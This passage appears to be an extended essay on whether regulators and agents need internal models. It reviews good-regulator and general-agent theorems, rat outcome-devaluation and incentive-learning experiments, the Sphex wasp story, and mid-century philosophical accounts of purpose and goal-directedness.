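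Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to show how trivial the model can be. A doorstop has one internal state and holds the door open by being there. The theorem applies to it, and its belief is always that the door is in one of the states in the regulating set. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects until one remains. The detective's internal state changes with what they learn, so the beliefs assigned to it change in a way that helps explain how they solve the case. The small thermostat is much closer to the doorstop, since it has only two beliefs and switches between them according to one bit from the sensor.

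Virgo and colleagues reject the advice that engineers must begin by building a model. Their definition of regulation is broad because it requires success from only one starting pair. Under this definition, a heater stuck at "off" counts as a good regulator of a room that happens to stay at 20 degrees.

### Ruffini's bound on worlds and regulators

Ruffini measures regulation by how much simpler it makes a record. Let K(off) be the description length of the temperature record without the regulator, and K(on) its description length with it. The complexity gap is

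Δ = K(off) − K(on)

and a good algorithmic regulator is one with a positive gap. A regulator program *R* contains a model of the world program *W* if the two share information, that is, if their mutual algorithmic information M(W:R) is above zero. For an observed record *x*, the main theorem is

P(W,R | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

where *C* is a constant that depends on the programming language.

The probability comes from a prior that gives a program of *L* bits a probability of 2^(−L), the chance of writing it by coin tosses. All the programs that print *x* have a combined prior of about 2^(−K(x)). Dividing a particular pair's prior, about 2^(−K(W,R)), by this total gives the pair a probability of about 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)) once *x* is known. The joint length K(W,R) equals K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R). The world program alone can print the unregulated record, so K(W) is at least K(off), apart from a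 constant. Since K(x) is K(on), the exponent is at most M(W:R) − Δ − K(R), plus a constant. Ruffini then drops K(R), which makes the bound looser but simpler.

In the earlier example, the world had 1,000,000 bits and the thermostat had 200, with 50 bits shared. Suppose the temperature record takes 10,000 bits without the thermostat and 400 with it. The gap is 9,600 bits, and the bound on the probability of this pair is C · 2^(−9,550). This seems to imply that a working thermostat must share thousands of bits with the world, but a 200-bit thermostat cannot share many more than 200.

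The bound applies to each pair separately, and there are a huge number of pairs. Every particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has a probability of 2^(−1,000), but one of them has to occur. Similarly, each detailed history of the weather can be extremely improbable even though thermostats that work in some such history are not improbable. Ruffini also concludes that the probability of the shared information falling *k* or more bits short of Δ is at most about 2^(−k), but this does not follow from a bound on single pairs.

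The probability of a world and regulator together depends on K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R). K(W) is the same for all regulators in the same world, so their relative probability depends only on K(R) − M(W:R), the number of bits each adds to the description of the world. The thermostat adds 150 bits, so it is less probable than a regulator that adds none by a factor of about 2^150, whatever the size of the gap. Regulators are therefore more probable if they are short or share most of their content with the world. Because the thermostat's own description is only 200 bits long, the prior can penalise it by a factor of at most about 2^200.

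The prior may not suit a real device. It treats the world and the regulator as if a single process that favours short programs had produced both, whereas a thermostat is made in a factory and anyone can inspect its mechanism. Ruffini warns that a simple record does not by itself prove shared information, because a simple world with a simple regulator would also produce one. He also describes the result as an interpretation of behaviour, which leaves open what mechanism is inside the regulator. The gap can also be near zero when regulation is good. If a heater keeps a room at 20 degrees and the room would otherwise stay at a steady 5, both records are simple, so the gap is small.

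### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens and colleagues asked what an agent must contain if, unlike a thermostat, it can carry out many different kinds of task. They define an agent as a rule that takes the history so far and a stated goal, and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

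The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. It has at least two actions, every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states do not change. Under these conditions, someone who can observe the agent's choices can work out the probability *P* that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

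√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a robot will push a sticky door 100 times, and each push has a 30 per cent chance of opening it. The robot succeeds if it first presses a red button and the door then opens at most *k* times, or if it first presses a blue button and the door then opens more than *k* times. The buttons do not affect the door, so the robot should press the one that matches the more likely result. At *k* = 29 blue is better, with a 54 per cent chance of success, and at *k* = 30 red is better, with 55 per cent. An observer who knows nothing about the door can find the value of *k* at which the robot switches from blue to red, and so estimate that the door opens on about 30 per cent of pushes.

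With *P* at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for goals of depth 101 and 0.022 for depth 1,001. However, the relative error can be very large for rare events, so a good but imperfect agent need not have learned them.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as they learned to reach deeper goals.

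This is a much richer model than a list of responses, because anyone who extracts it can predict what will follow from any series of actions. The theorem does not establish that the agent itself uses the information to plan. Richens and colleagues also proved that no such model can be extracted from agents whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their next action. The choices of such an agent can reveal which action is more likely to reach a state, but they put no limit on how likely any one action is to do so.

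*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between red and blue achieves at least half the best possible success and reveals nothing about the door. For agents that do not choose at random, Cifuentes showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that the error then falls faster, at a rate of log n / n.

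The extension also covers agents that cannot see the true state of the environment, even when every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and the agent has unlimited time. It uses all its knowledge in its first choice, and can then do as well as possible by moving at random. Cifuentes notes that a time limit might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment.

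### One goal or many

If *k* is always 30, the robot has to press red, and a designer can build it to always do so. The correct choice shows only that the door is more likely than not to open on at most 30 of 100 pushes. If *k* can be any number from 0 to 99, the robot needs the right answer for every value, and the hundred answers together determine the door's probability of opening to within a few per cent. A designer could store the answers as a list of a hundred buttons, but an observer could still work out the probability from the list.

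However, having many goals does not by itself require an agent to have a model. A thermostat dial with 16 positions sets 16 goals, and the same comparison of temperature with target serves them all. The thermostat can start with the wrong amount of heat and adjust it, whereas the robot must choose red or blue before the first push and cannot correct the choice later. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, which suits devices that can keep sensing and correcting. Their design must still reflect something about the world, but this can be as little as whether heating raises or lowers the temperature.

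Acting before an error appears requires more than correcting one afterwards. Conant and Ashby describe a cow that has a thermometer in its brain and is exposed to a stream of icy air. Its brain temperature rises without falling first, because the skin detects the cold and the body starts producing heat. This kind of response has to match the heat the cow is about to lose, which its brain temperature cannot yet show. Evolution can build in the right amount of heat production for familiar conditions. But to choose well among many unfamiliar courses of action, an animal would need information about the likely result of each.

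A single fixed goal, like the detective's, can also require a rich internal state when the right action depends on something the agent cannot currently observe. Even then, chance can sometimes replace memory. Cifuentes describes a world with three states, two of which look the same but need different actions. An agent without memory that always responds to the same sight with the same action never reaches the third state, but one that acts at random is certain to reach it eventually. Ashby's homeostat also relied on chance in place of memory.

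## Animals that act on what they know of the outcome

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects a pellet and wants one, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing, much as a falling temperature triggers a boiler. Psychologists who study animal learning call only the first kind of press goal-directed. They use the term strictly, for actions that depend on both the animal's knowledge that the action produces an outcome and the outcome's current value to the animal. A thermostat is goal-directed only in a looser sense, because it stores nothing about what the boiler does, and warmth has no value to it that could change.

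### Egg-rolling geese and the *Sphex* story

When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches her neck over it and rolls it back with the underside of her bill, as Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described in 1938. If someone takes the egg away halfway through, she keeps pulling her head back as if it were still there, but she stops making the small sideways movements that had kept it under her bill. Only part of the behaviour, then, responds to the egg. Müller adds in *The Foundations of Cognition* that geese accept a surprising variety of objects as eggs. The pull fails the strict test because, once begun, it does not depend on getting an egg back to the nest.

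A more famous example is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which stocks its burrow with paralysed crickets for its young. The female leaves a cricket at the entrance, goes in alone, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the popular version of the story, she does this every time the cricket is moved, and one experimenter moved it forty times. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in 1963, and Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made it famous. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that only looks intelligent.

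Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also described another colony of the same species whose wasps soon dragged the cricket straight in. Wooldridge's probable source, a popular biology book of 1931, included both Fabre's result and a contrary one from the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham, but Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result. The table gives the main counts that Keijzer collected.

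| Observer | Wasps | Visits repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre | *Sphex*, one colony | 40 in one wasp, until he gave up |
| Fabre | same species, another colony | two or three in the first wasp, varying in others |
| The Peckhams | one American *Sphex* | four, four and seven on three days |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | up to 20 |
| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | at most three or four |
| Brockmann | 31 American *Sphex* | 12 wasps completed all 15 trials, 10 broke the loop, 9 stopped for other reasons |

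Repeating the visit can also be useful. Teschner pointed out that some wasps turn round inside the burrow so they can come out head first and grasp the prey. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck.

These counts show that the wasp is not always trapped in the loop, but not that she acts on knowledge of the outcome, because a response that merely weakened with repetition would also stop after a few rounds. Baerends found better evidence of flexibility when he replaced burrows with plaster nests and changed the number of caterpillars inside. What a wasp found when she inspected a nest determined how much food she brought for the rest of that day and even the next. Her behaviour therefore depended on a memory of the nest's condition, but Baerends did not test whether it also depended on what her deliveries achieved.

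### Making the food aversive away from the lever

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised a direct test of the strict definition, known as outcome devaluation. They published it in 1981, and it has three stages:

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one food. They also receive a second food that comes whatever they do.
2. Away from the lever, one group becomes ill after eating the food it had worked for. The control group becomes ill after eating the free food. An injection of lithium chloride causes the illness, and several pairings make the rats avoid the food.
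3. The rats can press the lever again, but pressing now delivers nothing. Psychologists call this an extinction test.

The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the controls. New reinforcement cannot explain the difference, because no food came during the test and the illness had happened away from the lever. Pressing had therefore never led to illness or to food they now disliked. The earlier rewards had strengthened pressing in both groups, and a tendency simply to press at the sight of the lever would have survived the illness unchanged. The rats must have combined what they had learned at the lever with what they had learned about the food elsewhere.

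A rat might press a lever less because the cage reminds it of a food that made it sick, regardless of what it knows about the lever. Robert Rescorla addressed this possibility in experiments in 1992 and 1994. He trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then made one of the foods aversive. When he tested the rats without rewards, they mainly reduced the action that had earned the aversive food. A general dislike of the cage would have reduced both actions, since the rats performed both in the same cage.

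Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found that the effect also depends on how close an action is to the food. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in order, one on a lever and one on a chain. After a single session in which the sequence earned sugar solution, eight rats received lithium chloride immediately. The other eight, the controls, received it six hours later, too late to make the sugar aversive. During that session, the rats injected immediately afterwards had performed the two actions 5.8 and 6.9 times a minute, and the controls 5.5 and 6.5 times. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats that had been injected immediately performed the second action significantly less often than the controls, but the first action just as often.

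When the sugar became available again, the first group soon reduced both actions. In a further experiment, all the rats became ill immediately after the sugar session. Before the test, half of them tasted sugar again and the other half tasted only water. The rats that tasted sugar performed the first action less than the others, but tasting it again made no difference to the second action. Illness alone was not enough to reduce the first action, which was further from the food, because the rats had to taste the sugar to discover that they now disliked it.

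Balleine and Dickinson had earlier found that a single illness reduced rats' lever pressing only if they tasted the sugar again, but Rescorla's rats pressed less even without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues attribute the difference to a small flap in front of the food tray in the earlier experiments. Rats in those experiments had to press the lever and then push the flap, whereas Rescorla's could take the food directly, so pressing the lever was their last action before the food. This explanation fits another result, in which removing the flap made lever pressing directly sensitive to a change in hunger.

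### Breaking the link between action and outcome

The companion test leaves the food's value alone and changes what the action achieves. The strength of the link is the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose a press in a given second brings a pellet with a probability of 0.05, and no pellets come without a press, so the link between pressing and food is 0.05. If the experimenter adds free pellets with the same probability in every second without a press, the link falls to zero. Each press still leads to food as often as before, but pressing no longer gets the rat any extra food. A rat that acts on the link should stop pressing, whereas a rat whose tendency to press grows whenever food follows a press should continue. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes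 a harsher version, in which responding prevents a reward that would otherwise have come.

This test needs more controls than devaluation does. Free pellets also make a rat less hungry, so it would press less even under Powers's simple feedback loop, which contains no knowledge of what the lever does. An experimenter can check for this by using two actions that earn different foods, because free pellets of one kind should mainly reduce the action that earns that kind. Food also arrives during the test, so it may reinforce whatever else the rat is doing, such as waiting by the tray. A final test without food helps to separate this new learning from what the rat already knew.

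### Hunger acts through what the animal has learned

Hunger looks like a natural control parameter because it has roughly one dimension and changes with feeding. In Clark Hull's drive theory, published in 1943, the strength of a learned response depends directly on hunger. Under this theory, a rat that learned to press a lever while hungry should press less as soon as it is full.

In 1992 Bernard Balleine reported that it often does not. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes his design. Before any lever training, half of the rats ate the food pellets while they were not hungry. All the rats then learned to press a lever for pellets while hungry. After the last session, half of each group could eat freely in their home cages, while the rest still went without food for 22.5 hours a day. Balleine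 then tested their pressing without reward.

The full rats pressed less than hungry rats only if they had previously eaten pellets while full; otherwise they pressed as much. Balleine found the same pattern with a starch-based solution in place of pellets. He and Dickinson call the process incentive learning, because the animal has to learn what a food is worth to it in a given state by consuming it in that state.

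Lopez and colleagues repeated the experiment with thirst, using two sweet or starchy solutions and 32 rats. Every rat tasted its solution before training, some while thirsty and others after drinking freely. In the last training session, the four groups pressed between 271 and 314 times in half an hour. The table shows how much they pressed in the unrewarded test.

| First tasted the solution | Tested | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
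|---|---|---|
| thirsty | thirsty | 53 per cent |
| thirsty | not thirsty | 107 per cent |
| not thirsty | thirsty | 66 per cent |
| not thirsty | not thirsty | 40 per cent |

The most informative comparison is between the groups at 107 and 40 per cent. Both had learned to press while thirsty and neither was thirsty in the test, so they differed only in when they had first tasted the solution. Each group had just eight rats, and the gap between 40 and 53 per cent would not be convincing on its own.

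In a second experiment, 36 rats each tasted one solution while thirsty and another while not thirsty, then learned to earn one with a lever and the other with a chain. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they performed the action that earned the solution they had tasted while not thirsty less often. Thirst was the same for both actions, so it cannot by itself explain why the rats reduced one more than the other.

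The effect of drive, the control parameter here, therefore depended on experience. A change in hunger or thirst altered lever pressing only when the rat had learned what the reward was worth in the new state. The light made male mice attack or mount without comparable learning about an outcome, but those acts are innate.

Drive can still affect other behaviour directly. In Balleine's experiments, a change in hunger altered how often the rats pushed the flap to the food tray, even when it had no effect on their lever pressing. *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (Dickinson and Balleine, 1994) explains this with two processes. In the first, signals associated with food influence behaviour according to the animal's present state, even if it has never eaten the food in that state. In the second, knowledge of what an action produces influences behaviour through the value of the outcome,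 which the animal has to learn.

The essay *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* raises a puzzle that this distinction helps to explain. Rats learned that when a metal lever appeared, they would get a squirt of intensely salty water, which they disliked. When they later became short of salt for the first time in their lives, they immediately approached the lever and nibbled it, even though they had never experienced salt as satisfying. The rats did not have to do anything to receive the salt, so the lever was only a signal, and Dickinson and Balleine's first process could account for their behaviour.

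Not every learned action depends on incentive learning, however. In one experiment, thirsty rats earned sugar solution with one action and salt solution with another. When they became hungry, they favoured the action that had earned sugar, apparently without first having to taste the sugar solution while hungry. The change from thirst to hunger therefore affected their choice directly, whereas in earlier experiments a change from hunger to thirst had required new experience. It is unclear why the two changes differ.

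### When an action becomes a habit

In 1982 Adams found that devaluing the food did not reduce lever pressing in rats that had received much more training. Many psychologists concluded that repetition turns a goal-directed action into a habit, so that the sight of the lever triggers pressing regardless of the food's current value.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that an action becomes independent of its outcome because the animal stops experiencing how reward varies with effort, not because of the number of repetitions. Rats often work on a schedule in which a pellet becomes available after a random wait, and the next press delivers it. If the wait averages 30 seconds, a rat that presses at random moments ten times a minute gets a pellet about every 36 seconds. One that presses twice as fast gets a pellet about every 33 seconds, which is only 9 per cent more food. A well-trained rat also presses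 at a steady rate, so it rarely finds out what would happen if it pressed more or less. Dickinson noted that even brief training has a similar effect if the schedule keeps the link between effort and reward weak.

Rats trained for longer also eat many more pellets while hungry. In later experiments, this extra experience with the food, not the extra pressing, explained why briefly teaching rats that the pellets were less valuable when they were full had no effect. When the researchers let well-trained rats eat more pellets while full, hunger affected their pressing again. Some apparent habits may therefore persist because the animal has learned the food's high value too well to revise it quickly.

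Brain damage provides separate evidence for two kinds of control. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area of the frontal cortex ignore devaluation even after little training, while those with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic area remain sensitive to it even after a great deal. The same lever press can therefore be an action or a habit, depending on the animal's training and which parts of its brain are intact.

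Researchers have struggled to produce the effect of overtraining in people. The main success was an experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. Volunteers pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one snack until it no longer appealed to them. After one day of training they pressed less for that snack, but after three days they kept pressing.

Attempts to produce habits in people through extended training have mostly failed. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five such failures in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, and two later teams that closely followed the 2009 method also found no effect. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) found that repetition made actions feel more automatic without making people less sensitive to the outcome. It suggests that people may need weeks or months of practice to form habits,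 and notes that even the effect in animals does not always replicate. Molinero and colleagues found that the contingency test also failed to detect habits in people.

The two teams that repeated the 2009 experiment noticed that most volunteers in both groups kept pressing for the snack they were supposed to no longer want, and inferred that a single day had been enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected a simpler explanation, that the volunteers still wanted the snack. They might have stopped eating before they were full, or they might have wanted the snack for later, since they did not have to eat what they earned during the test.

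Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money, so that the devalued outcome meant losing money. Of the 107 students in the main analysis, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The extra training made no difference, and most students pressed less for the outcome that cost them money. Students were more likely to keep pressing if the devaluation had been less effective for them, and some of those who kept pressing had misunderstood the instructions. When the researchers reanalysed the two earlier data sets, they again found that weaker devaluation went with more persistent pressing.

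This makes the claim of a habit after one day much less convincing, because someone who still wants the outcome has a reason to continue. But the result does not rule out habits, because the study had a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect of roughly medium size and could have missed a smaller one. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also point to experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly but not when they had time to prepare, so deliberate control may hide habits in an unhurried test.

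### What a controller would need to pass these tests

A defender of simple controls can reply that the experiments rule out only a very limited controller. A loop whose only input is hunger cannot pass the devaluation test, because Adams and Dickinson's two groups were both hungry and had both been ill, yet they pressed the lever at different rates. A richer controller could pass if it recorded what each action produces, separately recorded what each outcome is worth in each bodily state, and combined the two records when the animal acts.

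A simple version of the rule is

A(a) = Σₒ ΔP(o,a) · v(o,s)

Here A(a) is the tendency to perform action *a*, ΔP(o,a) is the strength of its link to outcome *o*, and v(o,s) is the value of that outcome in bodily state *s*. The sum covers all the outcomes the action can produce.

Suppose pressing a lever raises the chance of a pellet by 0.1 and a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat. The tendency to press is the product of these, 1. If the rat has eaten pellets while full and learned that they are then worth only 2, a large meal reduces the tendency to 0.2. If it has never eaten them while full, the controller still uses 10 after the meal and the tendency stays at 1, as in Balleine's experiment. An illness that reduces the pellet's value to zero also reduces the tendency to zero, even if the lever was absent at the time. Adding free pellets until pressing no longer raises the chance of one also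 reduces the tendency to zero.

For two actions, two foods and two levels of hunger, the controller needs eight stored numbers, four for the links and four for the values. A habit system would need only four, one for the strength of each action at each level of hunger, but none of them would change if a food were made aversive away from the lever. The larger controller passes this test because it stores links and values separately. Its table of links is also a small model of what actions do, which the theorems on internal models do not require of a device with one fixed goal.

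A rat could pass even this test without knowing that pressing the lever produces pellets. The sight of the lever might remind the rat of pellets, and the thought of pellets might trigger pressing. An aversion to pellets would then weaken the pressing. Training with a lever and a chain that earn different foods does not rule this out, because each device could remind the rat of its own food. An experimenter can rule it out by giving the rat a single pole to push left for one food and right for the other. The sight of the pole is then paired equally with both foods, so a rat that avoids only the direction that earned the devalued food must have learned which movement produces which food.

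## When a simple mechanism counts as having a goal

A thermostat fails the psychologists' test for goal-directed action, but it seems closer to having a goal than a stone does. The modern attempt to explain this difference grew out of a wartime project in which Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell could reach it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the gap between a current state and an intended one.

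### Purpose as negative feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behaviour by what an outside observer can detect, whatever the mechanism. It counts any change in an object's relation to its surroundings as behaviour, then divides behaviour four times. Each row of the table after the first splits the left-hand kind in the row above.

| Question | If yes | If no |
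|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy? | active | passive, like a thrown stone |
| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | purposeful | random |
| Do signals from the goal guide the action while it happens? | feedback, as in a target-seeking torpedo | no feedback, as when a snake strikes too fast to correct its aim |
| Does the object anticipate where its target will be? | predictive, like a cat that heads off a running mouse | non-predictive, like an amoeba that follows a moving source |

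Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its movement does not lead to any such condition. A gun can be fired at random, whereas pursuing a target is part of how a target-seeking torpedo works. They called machines like the torpedo intrinsically purposeful.

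Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reserved the word "teleological", the traditional term for explanations by ends, for behaviour guided by negative feedback. They also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need such feedback, which is hard to reconcile with their example of a snake that strikes at a frog without correcting its movement on the way. Perhaps they meant only that the snake has to see the frog before it strikes.

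Explaining behaviour by its goals had a bad reputation because it seemed to make a later event cause an earlier one. Feedback avoids this problem because a controller responds to the current error. Rosenblueth and colleagues supported their comparison of people to machines by describing patients with a diseased cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, much as a badly damped machine overshoots its target by more each time. The resemblance is good evidence that reaching uses feedback, but much weaker evidence that having a purpose consists only of using feedback.

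### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought that almost everything would satisfy these definitions. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that a motionless object surrounded by moving ones would "behave", because its relation to its surroundings changes. He also noted that "correlation", without a special definition, means only that two things are related in some way. A rock that rolls downhill and stops against a fence ends up related to the fence in this sense.

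Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo may hit a ship, or it may run out of fuel and sink to the seabed. An observer who says its goal is the ship rather than the seabed seems to be thinking of what navies want.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they asked readers to imagine a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked whether it would make any important difference to the analysis if sensors and mechanical controls steered the car instead of a driver. They also denied that a machine's goal has to be its designer's. Tugby's *Teleology* illustrates this point with a complex weapon that could end up reliably killing targets nobody intended. Rosenblueth and Wiener thought an observer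 could look for a machine's goal by putting the machine in different situations and recording what it adjusts to.

This is a good answer to the objection that human purposes determine whether a mechanism has a goal, because the observer could discover a goal that no human wanted. It does less to keep the definition from applying too broadly. Tugby notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener seemed content to count a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed.

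Taylor's own account, given in a rejoinder, required a desire and a belief. He used both words broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold, even if he never thought about it. The dispute was older than cybernetics, as Taylor pointed out. Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* had reviewed a nearly identical thesis in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Perry's own provisional definition required that an action occur because it agreed with what the agent expected.

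### Goal-seeking as stability

Ashby reached a position similar to Wiener's, but he started from a machine that has no purpose. He argued that stability would make such a machine look purposeful. As Di Paolo puts it, an observer may regard a stable system as blindly obeying its nature or as showing great skill in returning to equilibrium despite disturbances. Both descriptions fit the same movements, so Ashby saw no need to treat purpose as a separate ingredient.

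By this standard, a pendulum seeks its lowest point just as a thermostat seeks 20 degrees. Ashby knew that many engineers would resist the comparison. In his 1956 book, he wrote that a mathematician can find feedback in a pendulum because its position and momentum affect each other, but that someone who builds machines would look for a connection that carries the effect back and find none.

Stability alone is too weak a test for having a goal, even in animals. A dead mouse's body settles at room temperature and returns there after any disturbance, but nobody thinks the mouse is seeking room temperature. Ashby could exclude this case because he called behaviour adaptive only if it kept the essential variables within the limits of survival. That restriction depends on which states are good for the animal as well as on stability, and other philosophers later based their accounts mainly on what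 is good for the animal.

### The same result under independent disturbances

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff tried to define what is special about an action that suits its circumstances. He called this "directive correlation". An action and a circumstance are directively correlated if both depend on some earlier condition, they jointly produce the same result over a range of values of that condition, and they could have been mismatched.

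In the heated room described earlier, an ideal controller adds 10 degrees of heat on the mild day and 30 on the cold one, so the room is at 20 both times. If the two amounts were swapped, the room would be at 40 on the mild day and 0 on the cold one. The heater could have produced either amount on either day, so we need to explain why it produced the amount that suited the weather each time. The explanation is that the amount of heat depends on the weather.

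Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, gave a more general version in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He considered a system of several parts in some state G, the candidate for its goal. A "primary variation" is a change in one part that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed the same. The system is directively organised towards G if, after such a change, its parts adjust so that it stays in G or moves back towards it. For example, a mammal's blood stays at about 90 per cent water because the kidneys remove more water after the animal drinks and the muscles release more into the blood after it sweats.

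Philosophers use "plasticity" for the ability to reach a goal by several routes and "persistence" for the ability to compensate for interference. Nagel treated both as matters of degree. For example, a stronger heater lets a thermostat hold its target temperature in colder weather, which makes the system more directively organised.

But a ball in a bowl passes the same test. If someone pushes it in any direction, it rolls back to the bottom unless the push sends it over the rim. A pendulum disturbed by a gust of wind also returns to rest, in smaller and smaller swings. Tugby asks why philosophers should not accept that the ball is goal-directed, but to a much lower degree than a homing missile. Nagel thought this would make the concept useless, because it would then apply to nearly every process that restores an equilibrium.

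### Nagel's independent variables

Nagel's remedy, which he developed from Sommerhoff's idea, was to require that the variables in a goal-directed system be independent. At any given moment, within limits, the value of one must be compatible with any value of the others. For a pendulum of weight *W* at an angle θ from the vertical, the force along its path is

F = −W sin θ

When a freely hanging pendulum is 10 degrees from the centre, the pull back is always 17 per cent of the bob's weight. But in a house at 18 degrees the boiler can be on or off, as an engineer can show by disconnecting the thermostat. Nagel used the same argument for the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning arms can take any position at any engine speed once someone detaches it.

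The meaning of the requirement depends on which variables have to be independent. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau went through the possible readings and found a problem with each.

| Requirement | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, since air temperature changes its length |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | A steel bob above a magnet passes, since gravity and magnetism both pull it back |
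| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | The blood-water system fails, since kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood |
| Disturbing and restoring forces are independent of each other | Working regulators fail, since their responses have to match the disturbance |
| The two are independent except where the system's structure links them | A marble in a bowl passes, since breaking the bowl removes the link |
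| The link between disturbance and response is not simple and direct | A pendulum passes if its design is elaborate enough |

For the last objection, Bedau hung a steel bob on a rubber band from a balloon, attached the device to another pendulum, and made the length of the band depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The result is very complicated, but it has no more of a goal than a plain pendulum.

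Bedau's examples show convincingly that independence and complexity are not enough for a mechanism to have a goal. They are weaker evidence against the older requirement of negative feedback combined with a separate energy supply. In a thermostat, a weak signal about the temperature error controls a separate fuel supply. None of Bedau's pendulums works like this. One has an electromagnet powered by a generator, but nothing adjusts the current when the bob strays. Adding a position sensor that did so would make the pendulum a servomechanism, and it would then be reasonable to treat it like a thermostat.

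Bedau would still disagree, because he thinks that equilibrium systems lack goals when their behaviour doesn't benefit anything. Suppose an animal's organ of balance were a marble-like object in a bowl-like cavity. The object would move exactly as a marble does in an ordinary bowl, but its movements would help the animal to stay upright, and we would readily say that the organ has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. For Bedau, the animal matters because, like a plant but unlike a whirlpool in a bath, it can be better or worse off.

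The proposal explains why the dead mouse's temperature seems irrelevant. A harder case is a thermostat that keeps heating a house after the last occupant has died, because it works as before but benefits nobody. Bedau could answer that the thermostat was made to benefit someone, but then its past would matter as well as its present effects.

Alternatively, the difference may lie partly in the observer. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes Nagel as leaving open whether the distinction always has an objective basis. He noted that before Newton, people had regarded even falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. Bedau replies that undiscovered organisms have goals even though nobody takes an interest in them, and that caring about where a marble stops does not give the marble a goal.

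### Absent goals, several goals and failure

Israel Scheffler raised a different difficulty in 1959. A cat may crouch at a mouse hole that has no mouse in it, and a rat may search a maze for food that someone has removed. If purpose requires signals from the goal, these animals have no purpose, because an absent mouse or missing food sends no signals. With no mouse there, it also makes little sense to ask whether the cat could reach it by several routes.

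The usual reply is to describe what the animal would do in other circumstances. In another of Scheffler's examples, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door. The door never opens, but if it had, the dog would have gone out. Tugby discusses an objection from the philosopher Lowell Nissen. If the weather outside were freezing, the dog might feel the cold and stay where it was, even though it had been trying to leave. A defender can add "provided that its goal did not change", but this uses the word "goal", which the account was supposed to explain.

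Tugby then asks what makes such a conditional statement true. If the dog would have gone out because leaving was its goal, the statement depends on the goal and cannot explain it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define a dog's goals by its behaviour. The problem is easier to solve for a thermostat, because its sensor, wiring and boiler determine what it would do at 15 degrees, and an engineer can describe these parts without mentioning a goal.

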